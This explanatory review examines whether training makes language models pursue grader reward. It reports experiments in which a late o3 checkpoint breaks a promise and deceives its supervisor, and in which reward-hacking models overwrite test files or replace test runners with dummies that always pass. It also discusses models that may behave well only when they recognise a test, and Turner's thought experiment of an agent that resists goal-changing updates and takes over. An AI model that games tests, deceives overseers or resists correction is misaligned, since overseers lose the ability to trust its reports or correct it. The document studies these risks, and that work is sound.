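The gap may grow partly because later checkpoints are better at remembering the documents while they work. On the ten added sets of tasks, among the responses with the longest reasoning, about 1% mentioned the invented preferences at the earliest checkpoint and 11% at the latest. The average gap still grew when the researchers repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled the preferences correctly. But in each of those ten sets, at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's responses did so, so the comparison rests on few examples.

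Another possibility is that graders are more closely associated with programming than users or executives, so a model that reasons more about programming also reasons more about graders. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they have not yet done so.

All of this evidence about o3 comes from a single training run. It also compares the grader's influence with that of only a few other parties. An authority outside that comparison, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, could influence the model more than any of them.

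### Keeping or breaking a promise

The researchers also tested honesty, because quotation marks have little moral significance. In one programming task, the model needs a restricted file-editing tool to finish, but to get the necessary access, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool. It can then complete the task only by breaking its promise.

One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped these two preferences. The researchers ran each copy of the model about 300 times.

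| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader, much more than the early checkpoint's did. In one run, it recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run the tests anyway, and decided to deceive the supervisor. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to avoid bad consequences.

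These numbers also help to separate two rows of the first table. "Do what the grader rewards" explains the late checkpoint's behaviour better than "pass the tests", the goal that a developer would have written down. A model that wanted to pass the tests for their own sake would have broken the promise whatever it believed about the grader, because that was the only way to finish. The late checkpoint broke it in only 9% of runs when it believed the grader rewards honesty, although the leadership in those same documents wanted the task finished.

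The documents may have had other effects. At the early checkpoint, both sets lowered promise-breaking well below its previous level, perhaps because they made honesty more salient. At the late checkpoint, learning that graders reward finishing left the rate at 87%, close to what it was before any document training, perhaps because the model already acted as though graders reward finishing. Almost all of the gap between the two sets therefore came from learning that graders reward honesty.

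Outside these experiments, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a security evaluation in July 2026 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of them had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and that most of the agents' joint effort still went into getting a passing score from the automatic scorer. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the others, which does not fit an agent that pursues only its own reward. METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour.

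### Models that learned to cheat on tests

Reward hacking, such as editing the tests to get a high score, does not by itself show that a model is a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues note that a model could learn to mark difficult tests as skipped without reasoning about what the grader wants.

They applied their method to two reward-hacking models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with tests that could be cheated. Averaged over the three opposing parties, the grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, it rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so memorised tricks would not obviously explain why the models became more willing to write code in the grader's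 preferred style.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov reach a different conclusion about what appears to be the same pair of models. They trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied tasks in which no single cheat was meant to work every time. The models overwrote test files, copied expected answers and created objects that counted as equal to anything. The gpt-oss model also replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. It often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so.

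Both models also cheated more often than before in unfamiliar environments, but not consistently. In one maze task, the files included a reward function that was easy to exploit. The model usually didn't look through the files, but it exploited the function the few times it found it. In other tasks, it tried the first trick it thought of and then stopped.

Yudelson and Ivanov argue that a general drive for reward should have produced fairly even gains wherever there was reward to exploit. They think the models instead learned a wide range of tricks and a slight preference for using them.

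The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if a model can learn to follow a grader's known preferences without learning to investigate unknown ones. In the experiments with invented documents, researchers supplied information about what graders reward, and the model only had to act on it. In the maze, the model had to look for that information. Training may even have discouraged investigation, since it included a slight penalty for long responses.

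The evaluations also differed in how much they resembled training. Almost all the training tasks involved software, and so did the tasks used to measure the grader gap. The models cheated much less outside software. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a more consistent reward-seeker.

In another experiment, the researchers added an instruction partway through training that forbade reward hacking in very strong terms. The models cheated less for a while and then returned to cheating, which still earned reward. In the transcripts the researchers read, the models never mentioned the instruction. So a plainly stated goal, given to a model that could understand it, had little lasting effect when training rewarded something else.

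### Narrow and general solutions

The dispute over tricks and drives is part of a wider question about what a model learns from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a particular set of examples. Those examples usually fit both a narrow lesson and a general one. A model trained on insecure code could learn to write insecure code or to be harmful in general. Researchers have found that models sometimes learn something closer to the general lesson and give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*.

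In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for training runs that would learn only the narrow lesson. They tried 29 schedules for changing the size of the updates during training, all with one model and one subject, hoping to reach a different solution to the same examples. None of the successful runs fitted the training examples equally well while behaving better on other questions.

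This suggests that gradient descent can reach a general solution at least as easily as a narrow one, even when the examples cover only one subject. But the search cannot rule out a narrow solution, and a different model or subject might have given a different result. The model's internal activations before fine-tuning predicted which answers would go wrong afterwards, so the effect depends partly on what the model had already learned.

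Harmful behaviour also spreads unevenly. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that it appears more readily when new prompts are similar in underlying structure to the training prompts. The uneven cheating that Yudelson and Ivanov saw fits this pattern.

In their models, the type of training also mattered. Fine-tuning on examples of harmful responses made both gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 broadly misaligned, but reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded cheating had almost no such effect. It produced frequent cheating and some reward-seeking but no sign of a generally malicious character, so if the models learned anything general from it, it was to pursue scores.

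*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* also provides some evidence that reinforcing one kind of reward hacking leads to cheating in other contexts. It also tested released models on tasks where cheating required causing serious harm and avoiding oversight. Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini cheated on more than half of these tasks, while five others, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, cheated on fewer than 10%. Some of the models that rarely cheated may have recognised that they were being tested, in which case their good behaviour could itself have been an attempt to satisfy a grader.

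### Training a chosen objective into a model

Developers who want a model to pursue a particular objective can do more than reward it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B to exploit the biases of a *reward model*, a network that scores responses in place of human raters. This objective is short to state, but what it requires depends on the situation. The roughly 50 biases included a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it is inappropriate, and a preference for answers about sport that ask about the user's favourite teams.

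The researchers first trained the model on documents that described these biases. Then they used *direct preference optimization*, which takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The preferred responses here exploited more biases. The researchers left five biases out of this stage to test whether the model would learn the general objective or just the individual behaviours.

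The model began to exploit the five missing biases too. When the researchers trained it only to imitate the better responses, without comparing them with worse ones, it learned the biases in the examples but exploited the missing ones less than it had before the second stage. They suggest that the filter may have let through some responses that could have used a missing bias but did not. Imitating those responses would have taught the model not to use that bias. In a comparison, the bias would usually be absent from both responses, so its absence would have little influence on what the model learned.

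This is good evidence that training can give a language model an objective that extends beyond the behaviours it practised. However, the first stage had already described the five missing biases. In a harder test, the researchers put a news article about a new bias in the prompt and checked whether the model exploited the bias more when the article attributed it to a reward model than to someone else, such as a mathematician. The difference was small and might have been due to chance. An earlier model with the same objective, based on Claude Haiku, showed an 11-point increase on this test. So the Llama model's objective of exploiting reward models' preferences extended only weakly to preferences it had just learned about.

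Sheshadri and colleagues also found one internal feature that became active when the model exploited many different biases and when it processed the documents describing them. This suggests that the behaviours share a mechanism. But the feature was also present in the original Llama, where it mostly responded to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so it was not specific to reward models.

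Training a behaviour into a model can also damage its other abilities. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a model that had learned to make decisions by answering with a single "yes" or "no". It had learned the target behaviour, but it gave no explanation when researchers asked it to explain a decision. The paper recommends checking that a model organism keeps its general abilities and natural way of writing, as well as showing the trait it was built to have.

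### One aim or many habits

There is a theoretical reason to expect models to adopt scoring well as a general aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training may favour a single goal that applies in every context, because training then reinforces the same pattern of thinking in more situations. Suppose a model trains on 50 kinds of task, each with its own cheat. Training reinforces each cheat in only one kind of task, but it can reinforce "work out what the grader wants and do it" in all 50.

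A habit may still be easier to learn, because turning it into action takes less machinery. Redwood Research accepts that a mixture of narrower motivations could fit training equally well. It also notes that some training techniques can help a model with the intended motivations score nearly as well as a reward-seeker.

The strongest evidence for the general aim is that changing a model's beliefs about graders changed its behaviour in ways that training had probably never rewarded directly. A habit of editing test files, for example, would not make a model switch from double to single quotation marks. Some evidence also comes from the model's internal representations. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited training environments differently from others, and that this difference grew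 during training. Steering the model's activations away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, so the model was using that representation.

The evidence for habits is that the effect depends heavily on context. Models that cheated readily on software tasks often did not cheat elsewhere, and the rise in o3's grader gap was weak on some kinds of task. The researchers who measured that rise think a model may seek reward in one setting, such as coding, but not in another, such as ordinary conversation.

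A reasonable reading is that reinforcement learning made these models follow graders' preferences more in settings that resemble their training. This tendency is broader than a set of tricks, but there is little evidence that it was a single aim behind everything the models did. It also differs from the written goal. The reward function rewarded passing tests, but the late o3 checkpoint was usually willing to fail them if it believed the grader preferred honesty.

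Even when a model follows the grader, several aims could explain it. Redwood Research distinguishes an AI that wants reward for a whole episode from one that only cares how strongly training will reinforce its current action, which depends on the reward that follows the action. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode, so without discounting, the same reward follows every action and the two AIs behave identically. A third AI might want influence over how the model behaves after release, and satisfy graders because that helps it survive training. Contrastive documents would not distinguish these AIs as long as each had a reason to please the grader.

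One proposed way to tell whether a model wants reward for the current episode or influence after release is to offer it real control over its own reward in an isolated computer system and tell it truthfully what is happening. A model that wants reward should set it to the maximum, even if its developers then decide not to release it, while one that wants influence should decline. But the test depends on the model believing the offer, and it might reasonably suspect that its developers would interrupt it and train the behaviour away.

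## Arguments from the diamond thought experiment and from evolution

The agents in CoinRun and Sokoban are far less capable than the systems that worry many AI safety researchers. To reason about what training would do to those systems, researchers have relied heavily on a thought experiment about diamonds and on biological evolution, the search process that produced human intelligence.

Diamond is carbon with its atoms in a particular repeating arrangement, a far shorter description than anyone can give of human welfare. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, posed the puzzle of how someone, even with unrealistic amounts of computing power, could make an AI that definitely produces as much diamond as possible. The puzzle removes the difficulty of stating what people value, so any difficulty that remains comes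 from aiming an AI at a target.

### What a diamond reward needs

Turning the definition into a reward makes it longer, because the designer has to decide which region of space to count, how to treat impurities and atoms on the crystal's surface, and whether to subtract diamonds that would have existed anyway. This work is tedious but finite, and a crystallographer could help.

The bigger problem is that the physical world, unlike Minecraft, has no variable that holds the number of diamonds. The designer needs a detector, a set of examples and a place for the agent to act, and each introduces its own proxies. A good fake may fool the detector, the examples may all be cut gems under bright lights, and a simulated diamond may be little more than a picture of one.

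### Turner's training story

In 2022 Alex Turner, who had argued that a trained agent need not pursue reward, described how ordinary training might still produce an AI that makes a great many diamonds. He made up the details and did not mean them as a forecast. The scenario counts as a success even if the AI kills everyone, because the only criterion is whether it ends up making diamonds.

1. A network learns about the world by predicting large amounts of data and by imitating people. Some of these people walk towards diamonds because they want them. The network ends up with a concept of diamonds but no particular interest in them.
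2. Trainers put the network in charge of a robot and reward it for approaching diamonds. They penalise it for approaching things it might confuse with diamonds.
3. The tasks get harder, from walking to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving real mazes. Every task ends with a diamond and a reward, so diamonds are what the rewarded episodes have in common.
4. The agent comes to understand its own training. If it still cares mainly about diamonds, it can predict that some updates would make it care less about them, and that fewer diamonds would result. It avoids those updates, for example by trying out changes on a copy of itself first.
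5. The agent takes over the world, resolves the conflicts among its own motivations, and makes diamonds.

Turner's examples for the second stage each count against a particular proxy:

| In front of the robot | Result of approaching | Proxy that loses reward |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond | Reward | None |
| A sapphire | Penalty | Gems |
| A shiny white object | Penalty | Shiny things |
| Some other small object | Penalty | Small things |
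| Five chairs | Penalty | Objects in general |

In the third stage, the trainers also offer the agent gambles. They penalise it for choosing a guaranteed two diamonds and reward it for choosing a 50% chance of five. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so this pushes the agent towards caring about the expected number of diamonds.

Turner calls the learned influences on decisions that training produces *shards*, and they become active in particular situations. His final agent has a strong diamond shard, but it also wants power, likes winning games, and cares a little about reward and human approval. He was not trying to get a pure diamond maximizer. He thinks it is extremely hard to get an agent that settles on optimizing one simple quantity, and that MIRI chose the wrong puzzle. So even in this optimistic story, a simple reward does not produce an agent with a simple goal.

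The second stage has the strongest experimental support. Turner's examples are distinguishing situations, and moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels had roughly the effect he would predict. His robot also starts with the relevant concept, unlike the CoinRun agents. The maze network is attracted to both the cheese and the corner, depending on context, which looks like the kind of mixture he expects.

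The early stages of Turner's story matter a great deal if first attractions last, as they did in Brown and Young's mazes. Lasting attractions help Turner's argument if the robot's first strong attraction is to diamonds. If it is to sparkle instead, the robot will already approach most diamonds, so later training will have less to correct. Experiments on these small agents could not test the fourth stage, because the agents could not understand their own training.

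### Soares's objections

Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that the plan would produce a capable AI that cared about diamonds. He argued that training only about diamonds produces an unintelligent robot that steers towards them. He added that if the trainers include tasks that require thought, the rewards also reinforce other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered that his hard tasks all end with a diamond, but agreed that the agent would develop other motivations too.

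Soares also expected the agent to come to value related things, such as glittering objects, stones cut in a particular style, or being near diamonds rather than having more of them exist. Turner asked why these values would replace an interest in diamonds instead of existing alongside it. He accepted that the diamond shard might fail to form properly, and called this one of the main ways he expected the story to go wrong, but he thought fairly simple changes to training might prevent it.

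Whether "alongside" is good enough depends on how the agent combines its motivations. Suppose it values a diamond at 3 and a glass bead at 1, and can make either one diamond or ten beads from the same materials. If it simply adds up the values, it makes only beads, because 10 is more than 3. But suppose each extra diamond or bead matters less than the last, so that with *d* diamonds and *b* beads the agent's total value is

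$$3\ln d + \ln b$$

It then uses three quarters of its materials for diamonds. The same two motivations lead to no diamonds in one case and a great many in the other. Soares expects an outcome closer to the first, with a universe full of something that isn't diamond. Turner expects a compromise between the motivations, like the one people with different wants reach when they trade.

They also disagreed about what happens when the agent reflects on its motivations. Soares pointed out that the strongest feeling does not always prevail. Someone who loves mocking a rival group and feels only slightly uneasy about it may still give it up after thinking it over. Turner called the worry legitimate but replied that an agent that chooses plans mostly by how many diamonds they produce would reject a plan to become something that makes none. Another critic suggested that the motivations most closely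 tied to planning, such as curiosity or a desire for power, would prevail because they would guide the reflection. This seems a serious problem for Turner's argument, which assumes that the diamond shard controls the agent's decisions when it starts to reflect.

Finally, Soares said that Turner had changed the question. MIRI's puzzle was meant to teach researchers how to give any mind any goal, and a recipe that happens to produce a system with some interest in diamonds would not do that. Turner compared his proposal to the advice to use deep learning for computer vision, which is good advice even though it doesn't explain how the resulting network processes images.

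### Faulty labels

The second stage depends on trainers who can tell what the robot is approaching. One critic considered this dependence the main flaw in the story. If the trainers make mistakes, an agent motivated to match their judgements will earn more reward than one motivated to seek diamonds, so the agent may learn to satisfy the labelling process instead.

Suppose the trainers judge 1,000 scenes and get 20 wrong, each time mistaking a piece of glass that caught the light for a diamond. "Approach diamonds" matches 980 of their judgements, while "approach what the trainers take for a diamond" matches all 1,000. How much this matters depends on how training strengthens a motivation. If strength grows in proportion to the number of correct scenes, the second motivation becomes about 2% stronger than the first. If each correct scene doubles the strength, the second becomes about a million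 (2²⁰) times stronger. The critic expected something like the doubling. Turner expected a smoother relationship, in which a few mistakes make the diamond shard slightly weaker and add some odd habits. The critic later said that the exact rate wasn't essential, because long training on varied data could also favour the motivation that fits the labels best.

Turner also replied that the network already has a concept of diamonds when the rewards begin but has never seen the labelling process, and he imagined only 50 to 1,000 labelled approaches. Quintin Pope, who also defends Turner's approach, added that learners are bad at inferring hidden causes. People do not work out that they have reward circuits just by noticing what they enjoy, and networks readily memorise exceptions to a simple rule.

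But the agent only needs to pick up a simple pattern in the errors, not understand the whole labelling process. In one well-known case, a simulated robot hand trained on human judgements learned to hover between the camera and a ball, which made it appear to be holding the ball. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be deadly, MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the general point that human raters make regular errors with short descriptions, so the best prediction of their ratings includes the errors. Random slips are much less dangerous, since no simple rule predicts them.

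Turner's reply about timing seems weaker for language models, which learn about graders before they receive any reward. The promise test with o3 showed that such a model can act on its beliefs about a grader. But the test involved no mislabelled examples, so it doesn't show how many label errors would make a model follow the grader instead of the intended goal.

### When the agent's picture of the world changes

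A robot that learns about diamonds from camera images may later learn about atoms, and then replace atoms with a better theory. At each step, something in the robot's new model of the world has to take over the role that "diamond" had in the old one. Turner gives an example unrelated to chemistry, in which an agent learns to like being near diamonds while it believes it is a robot. It then discovers that it is a program running on many servers, and it is no longer obvious what "near" means.

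Turner lists this as an open question, but he doesn't think the agent needs an exact definition. Its diamond shard responds more strongly to things that are more like typical diamonds, so the agent steers towards typical diamonds. People want diamonds in the same way, without first deciding how pure one has to be. Once the agent is smart enough, it also has a reason to protect its concept of a diamond, because losing that concept would lead to fewer diamonds.

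A typical diamond may not be what most strongly activates the agent's concept of a diamond. Turner imagines that the agent's diamond detector responds very strongly to diamond-shaped colonies of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year. He argues that the agent would not look for this flaw, for the same reason that someone who values time with friends would not look for a way to be fooled into thinking they were with friends. A commenter asked how looking for such flaws differs from thinking hard about what to do, since a long search for appealing plans may also turn up plans that appeal for the wrong reasons. Turner was confident that the two differ but had not yet worked out a general rule for the difference.

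Language models make part of the problem easier. A model that has learned a diamond's crystal structure, hardness, price and uses has many ways to identify diamond in a new theory of physics, just as physicists can find Newton's laws inside relativity. But this only helps with the concept. The model's motivation might be tied to "carbon crystal" or to "gem that people prize", which pick out the same stones in a jeweller's shop but differ on a huge, dull slab of industrial diamond.

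MIRI's list makes the broader claim that nobody knows how to use rewards to make a system care about things in the world and not just its sensory inputs or reward. Turner replies that nobody knows how to make a system care specifically about its inputs or reward either. People's reward circuits respond only to signals inside the body, yet people still end up caring about their families. This is a good reason to think that caring about the outside world is possible, but it gives a designer very little help in choosing which part of the world a system will care about.

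One proposal is to train the agent in simulated worlds with different underlying physics, so that it has to keep the same target as its theory of physics changes. Researchers could try this on a small scale. But an agent that understood the purpose of the training might behave well until the training was over.

### The argument from evolution

Natural selection has a criterion that is about as short as "make diamonds". It favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. Biologists use the term *inclusive genetic fitness* because relatives carry some of the same genes, so helping them counts too. A gene for helping a relative tends to spread when

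$$rb > c$$

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the relative, both measured in offspring, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is one half.

The argument from evolution then has four steps:

1. Natural selection applied this criterion to our ancestors for a very long time.
2. It produced people who want food, sex, love and status, which went together with fitness in the ancestral environment. It did not produce people who aim at fitness.
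3. When technology changed the environment, these wants came apart from fitness. People invented contraception and sweeteners with no calories.
4. Gradient descent also keeps whatever scores well, so a system trained on a simple criterion will probably end up pursuing things that went together with the criterion in training.

The first three steps succeed in showing that a simple, exact criterion may not become the learned goal. The CoinRun agents show the same thing. In the case of evolution, the learner also became generally intelligent, and the problem appeared late. *AGI Ruin* points out that people had modern minds for tens of thousands of years before contraception and other technologies separated what they wanted from what increased their fitness. If AI follows the same pattern, good behaviour during most of its development would be poor evidence of how it will behave later.

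Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' summary of the book describes it as a warning to people who think that repeatedly selecting friendly AIs will produce friendly AIs. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them became a big one when they could make fast food and Oreos. In Yudkowsky's version, an alien studies early humans and tries to guess what they will eat once they have technology. The alien might reasonably predict bear fat with honey and salt, but probably wouldn't think of ice cream.

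### Genomes, brains and breeders

The fourth step has attracted most of the criticism. Natural selection changes genomes, which are not much like trained networks. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* argues that evolution selected the brain's architecture, its starting state and its rules for learning, whereas gradient descent is itself a rule for learning. On this view, gradient descent is more like the learning that happens within one person's lifetime.

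| | Natural selection | Learning in one lifetime | Training a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genomes | Connections in a brain | Weights |
| What provides the score | Survival and reproduction | Reward circuits in the brain | The designer's reward function |
| How often it updates | Each generation | All the time | After each batch of examples |
| Who picks the situations | Nobody | Parents, teachers and the learner | Mostly the designer |

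Turner and Pope both favour the comparison with human learning. Pope once estimated that about 66% of his evidence on how training relates to learned goals came from human learning and only 4% from evolution. The rest came from sources such as economics and machine learning. He argued that human evolution happened once, while billions of people have grown up with slightly different brains and experiences. People who grew up loving dogs usually go on wanting dogs to exist and be happy. Even people born blind, who miss every reward that depends on sight, grow up with recognisably human values. People's liking for ice cream is also less surprising on this view, because a child tastes it, enjoys it and wants more.

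Critics reply that all those people share nearly the same reward circuits, which evolution had already tuned. A designer has to find a suitable reward function first, and that search may look more like evolution.

Human learning also gives little support to the idea that a trained system pursues its written goal. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure and killed everyone else. Pope agrees that people do not maximize their own reward, and claims only that what they come to value is predictably related to what they found rewarding. The comparisons with evolution and human learning therefore both suggest that a network may learn something other than its reward function. They have different implications for how strange the result will be and whether anyone can predict it. Brown and Young predicted agents' preferences from the agents' training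 history, which is modest evidence for Pope's claim, although they first needed to observe many similar agents.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to breeding animals. A breeder chooses the trait, watches the animals and can change the test if they start to develop the wrong trait. Natural selection does none of this, but researchers do when they notice that an agent ignores the coin and start moving the coin around. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, thought that breeding for friendliness could plausibly work far beyond present human abilities before breaking down, if the smartest of the friendly people ran it carefully at every stage. The weakness is that breeders can select only for what they can observe, so an animal that is gentle only when someone is watching would pass the test.

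Another reply, concerning step 3, is that human behaviour carried over to the new environment fairly well. Modern people tell stories, make friends and enjoy meals, much as their ancestors did, and many still want children for their own sake. A speaker in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this argument, answers that fitness appears nowhere in human motivation, and that the link between parental love and fitness has weakened as people gained more options. Both descriptions can be right, because modern people can resemble their ancestors closely while matching the criterion that selected those ancestors poorly. The resemblance to ancestors is relevant to AI developers because they can choose the training situations as well as the criterion. But carrying over fairly well may not be enough, since a system that kept 95% of its goals through each round of redesigning itself would have about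 0.6% left after 100 rounds.

Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not have attached their desires to one, whereas a language model does have a concept of diamonds. Evolution therefore looks more like CoinRun than like Turner's story, in which training only has to connect an existing concept to action.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection and gradient descent differ, and think some of the differences make matters worse. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, one of their online supplements to the book, says that love and friendship evolved because of conditions that current AI training lacks, such as having to cooperate and find mates in small groups of hunter-gatherers. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another supplement, suggests that any method for growing a superintelligence will run into some complications, even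 if they have no parallel in biology. If that is right, most objections to the analogy don't undermine the conclusion. But evolution then only illustrates a general expectation about complicated systems, and a reader who doesn't share that expectation has been given just one example to support it.

### Why reality might correct beliefs but not goals

*AGI Ruin* also argues that skills should carry over to new situations better than goals do. Training corrects an agent's false beliefs because they make its predictions fail, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal as long as that goal leads to the same actions as the right one.

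*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a third supplement to the book, explains the first half with a scoring rule. Suppose the sky is blue on 80% of days, and a system earns a score equal to the probability it gave to whatever happened. If it honestly says 80%, it averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it always says 100%, it averages 0.80, so this rule encourages overconfidence. The usual remedy is to score the logarithm of the probability. A system that says *p* then averages

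$$0.8\ln p + 0.2\ln(1-p)$$

which is highest at exactly *p* = 0.8. The average is −0.50 there, compared with −0.93 at 99% and −0.69 at 50%. Two good predictors with the same information will therefore end up saying nearly the same thing, however they work inside.

No similar rule determines a goal. The supplement cites a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern that, roughly, anyone who chooses consistently acts as though they had a set of beliefs and a *utility function*, a numerical ranking of outcomes. The theorem puts almost no limit on which outcomes rank highest, so two people with the same beliefs can pursue opposite goals.

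An obvious response is that the reward function can correct goals. If half of the training examples test whether a system does the right thing, the wrong goal lowers its reward just as a false belief would. Defenders of the argument give two reasons why this may not be enough. First, a system with an unrelated goal, such as calculating digits of pi, might believe that making diamonds is the best way to serve that goal for now, and it would then receive full reward. Second, getting better at one video game tends to help with others, but it doesn't make a system care about diamonds. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* similarly claims that general capabilities usually lower a model's training loss and alignment usually doesn't.

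The experiments with small agents mostly fit this argument. In CoinRun, an agent that jumps badly loses reward on nearly every level, while an agent with the wrong goal loses reward only on levels where its goal and the intended one require different actions. Once training included enough of those levels, the reward corrected the agents.

Go shows that beliefs and goals differ less sharply than the argument implies. KataGo's false belief that its rings of stones were safe survived because self-play hardly ever produced the situations that would have exposed it, and a wrong goal can survive for the same reason. Its goal of winning was more robust because every finished game tested it. Training therefore corrects an error in a belief or a goal to the extent that the error reduces reward during training. Goals are still at a disadvantage because some wrong goals never reduce reward, such as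 those of a reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly or the system that wants digits of pi.

*Sharp left turn discourse an opinionated review* describes a related dispute. Optimists say that if an AI is robustly motivated to be helpful, that motivation can guide it in a very wide range of situations. Pessimists ask how anyone knows that the AI has that motivation. These positions are compatible, and the disagreement is mainly about what training produced before the new situations arrived.

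### Which steps an experiment could check

Arguments like these can show that a conclusion doesn't follow or that an outcome is possible, but not how likely the outcome is. Evolution is a counterexample to the claim that a simple criterion always becomes the learner's goal. If every stage of Turner's story is possible, the story refutes the claim that ordinary reward training could never produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds. Nobody has measured how often each of the story's five stages would work, and small differences in those rates would greatly change the overall chance of success. If each stage independently worked 80% of the time, the whole story would succeed about 33% of the time. At 95% per stage, it would succeed about 77% of the time.

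The early stages are testable now. Researchers could take a robot model that already recognises diamonds, train it on Turner's scenes, and then offer it rough diamonds, convincing fakes and large industrial slabs. They could also mislabel 1%, 2% or 5% of the scenes in a consistent way, and see whether the robot's interest in the mislabelled objects grows gradually or suddenly becomes dominant. The results would bear directly on the dispute about faulty labels. One of Turner's readers suggested training a very large number of agents with different rewards, then using the results to design the next batch.

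The later stages are much harder to test, because they involve an agent that understands its own training. Such an agent might choose the real diamond in every test because it cares about diamonds, or because it has worked out what the researchers hope to see. The reader who proposed training all those agents also raised this problem, worrying that those that seemed to improve might just be better liars.
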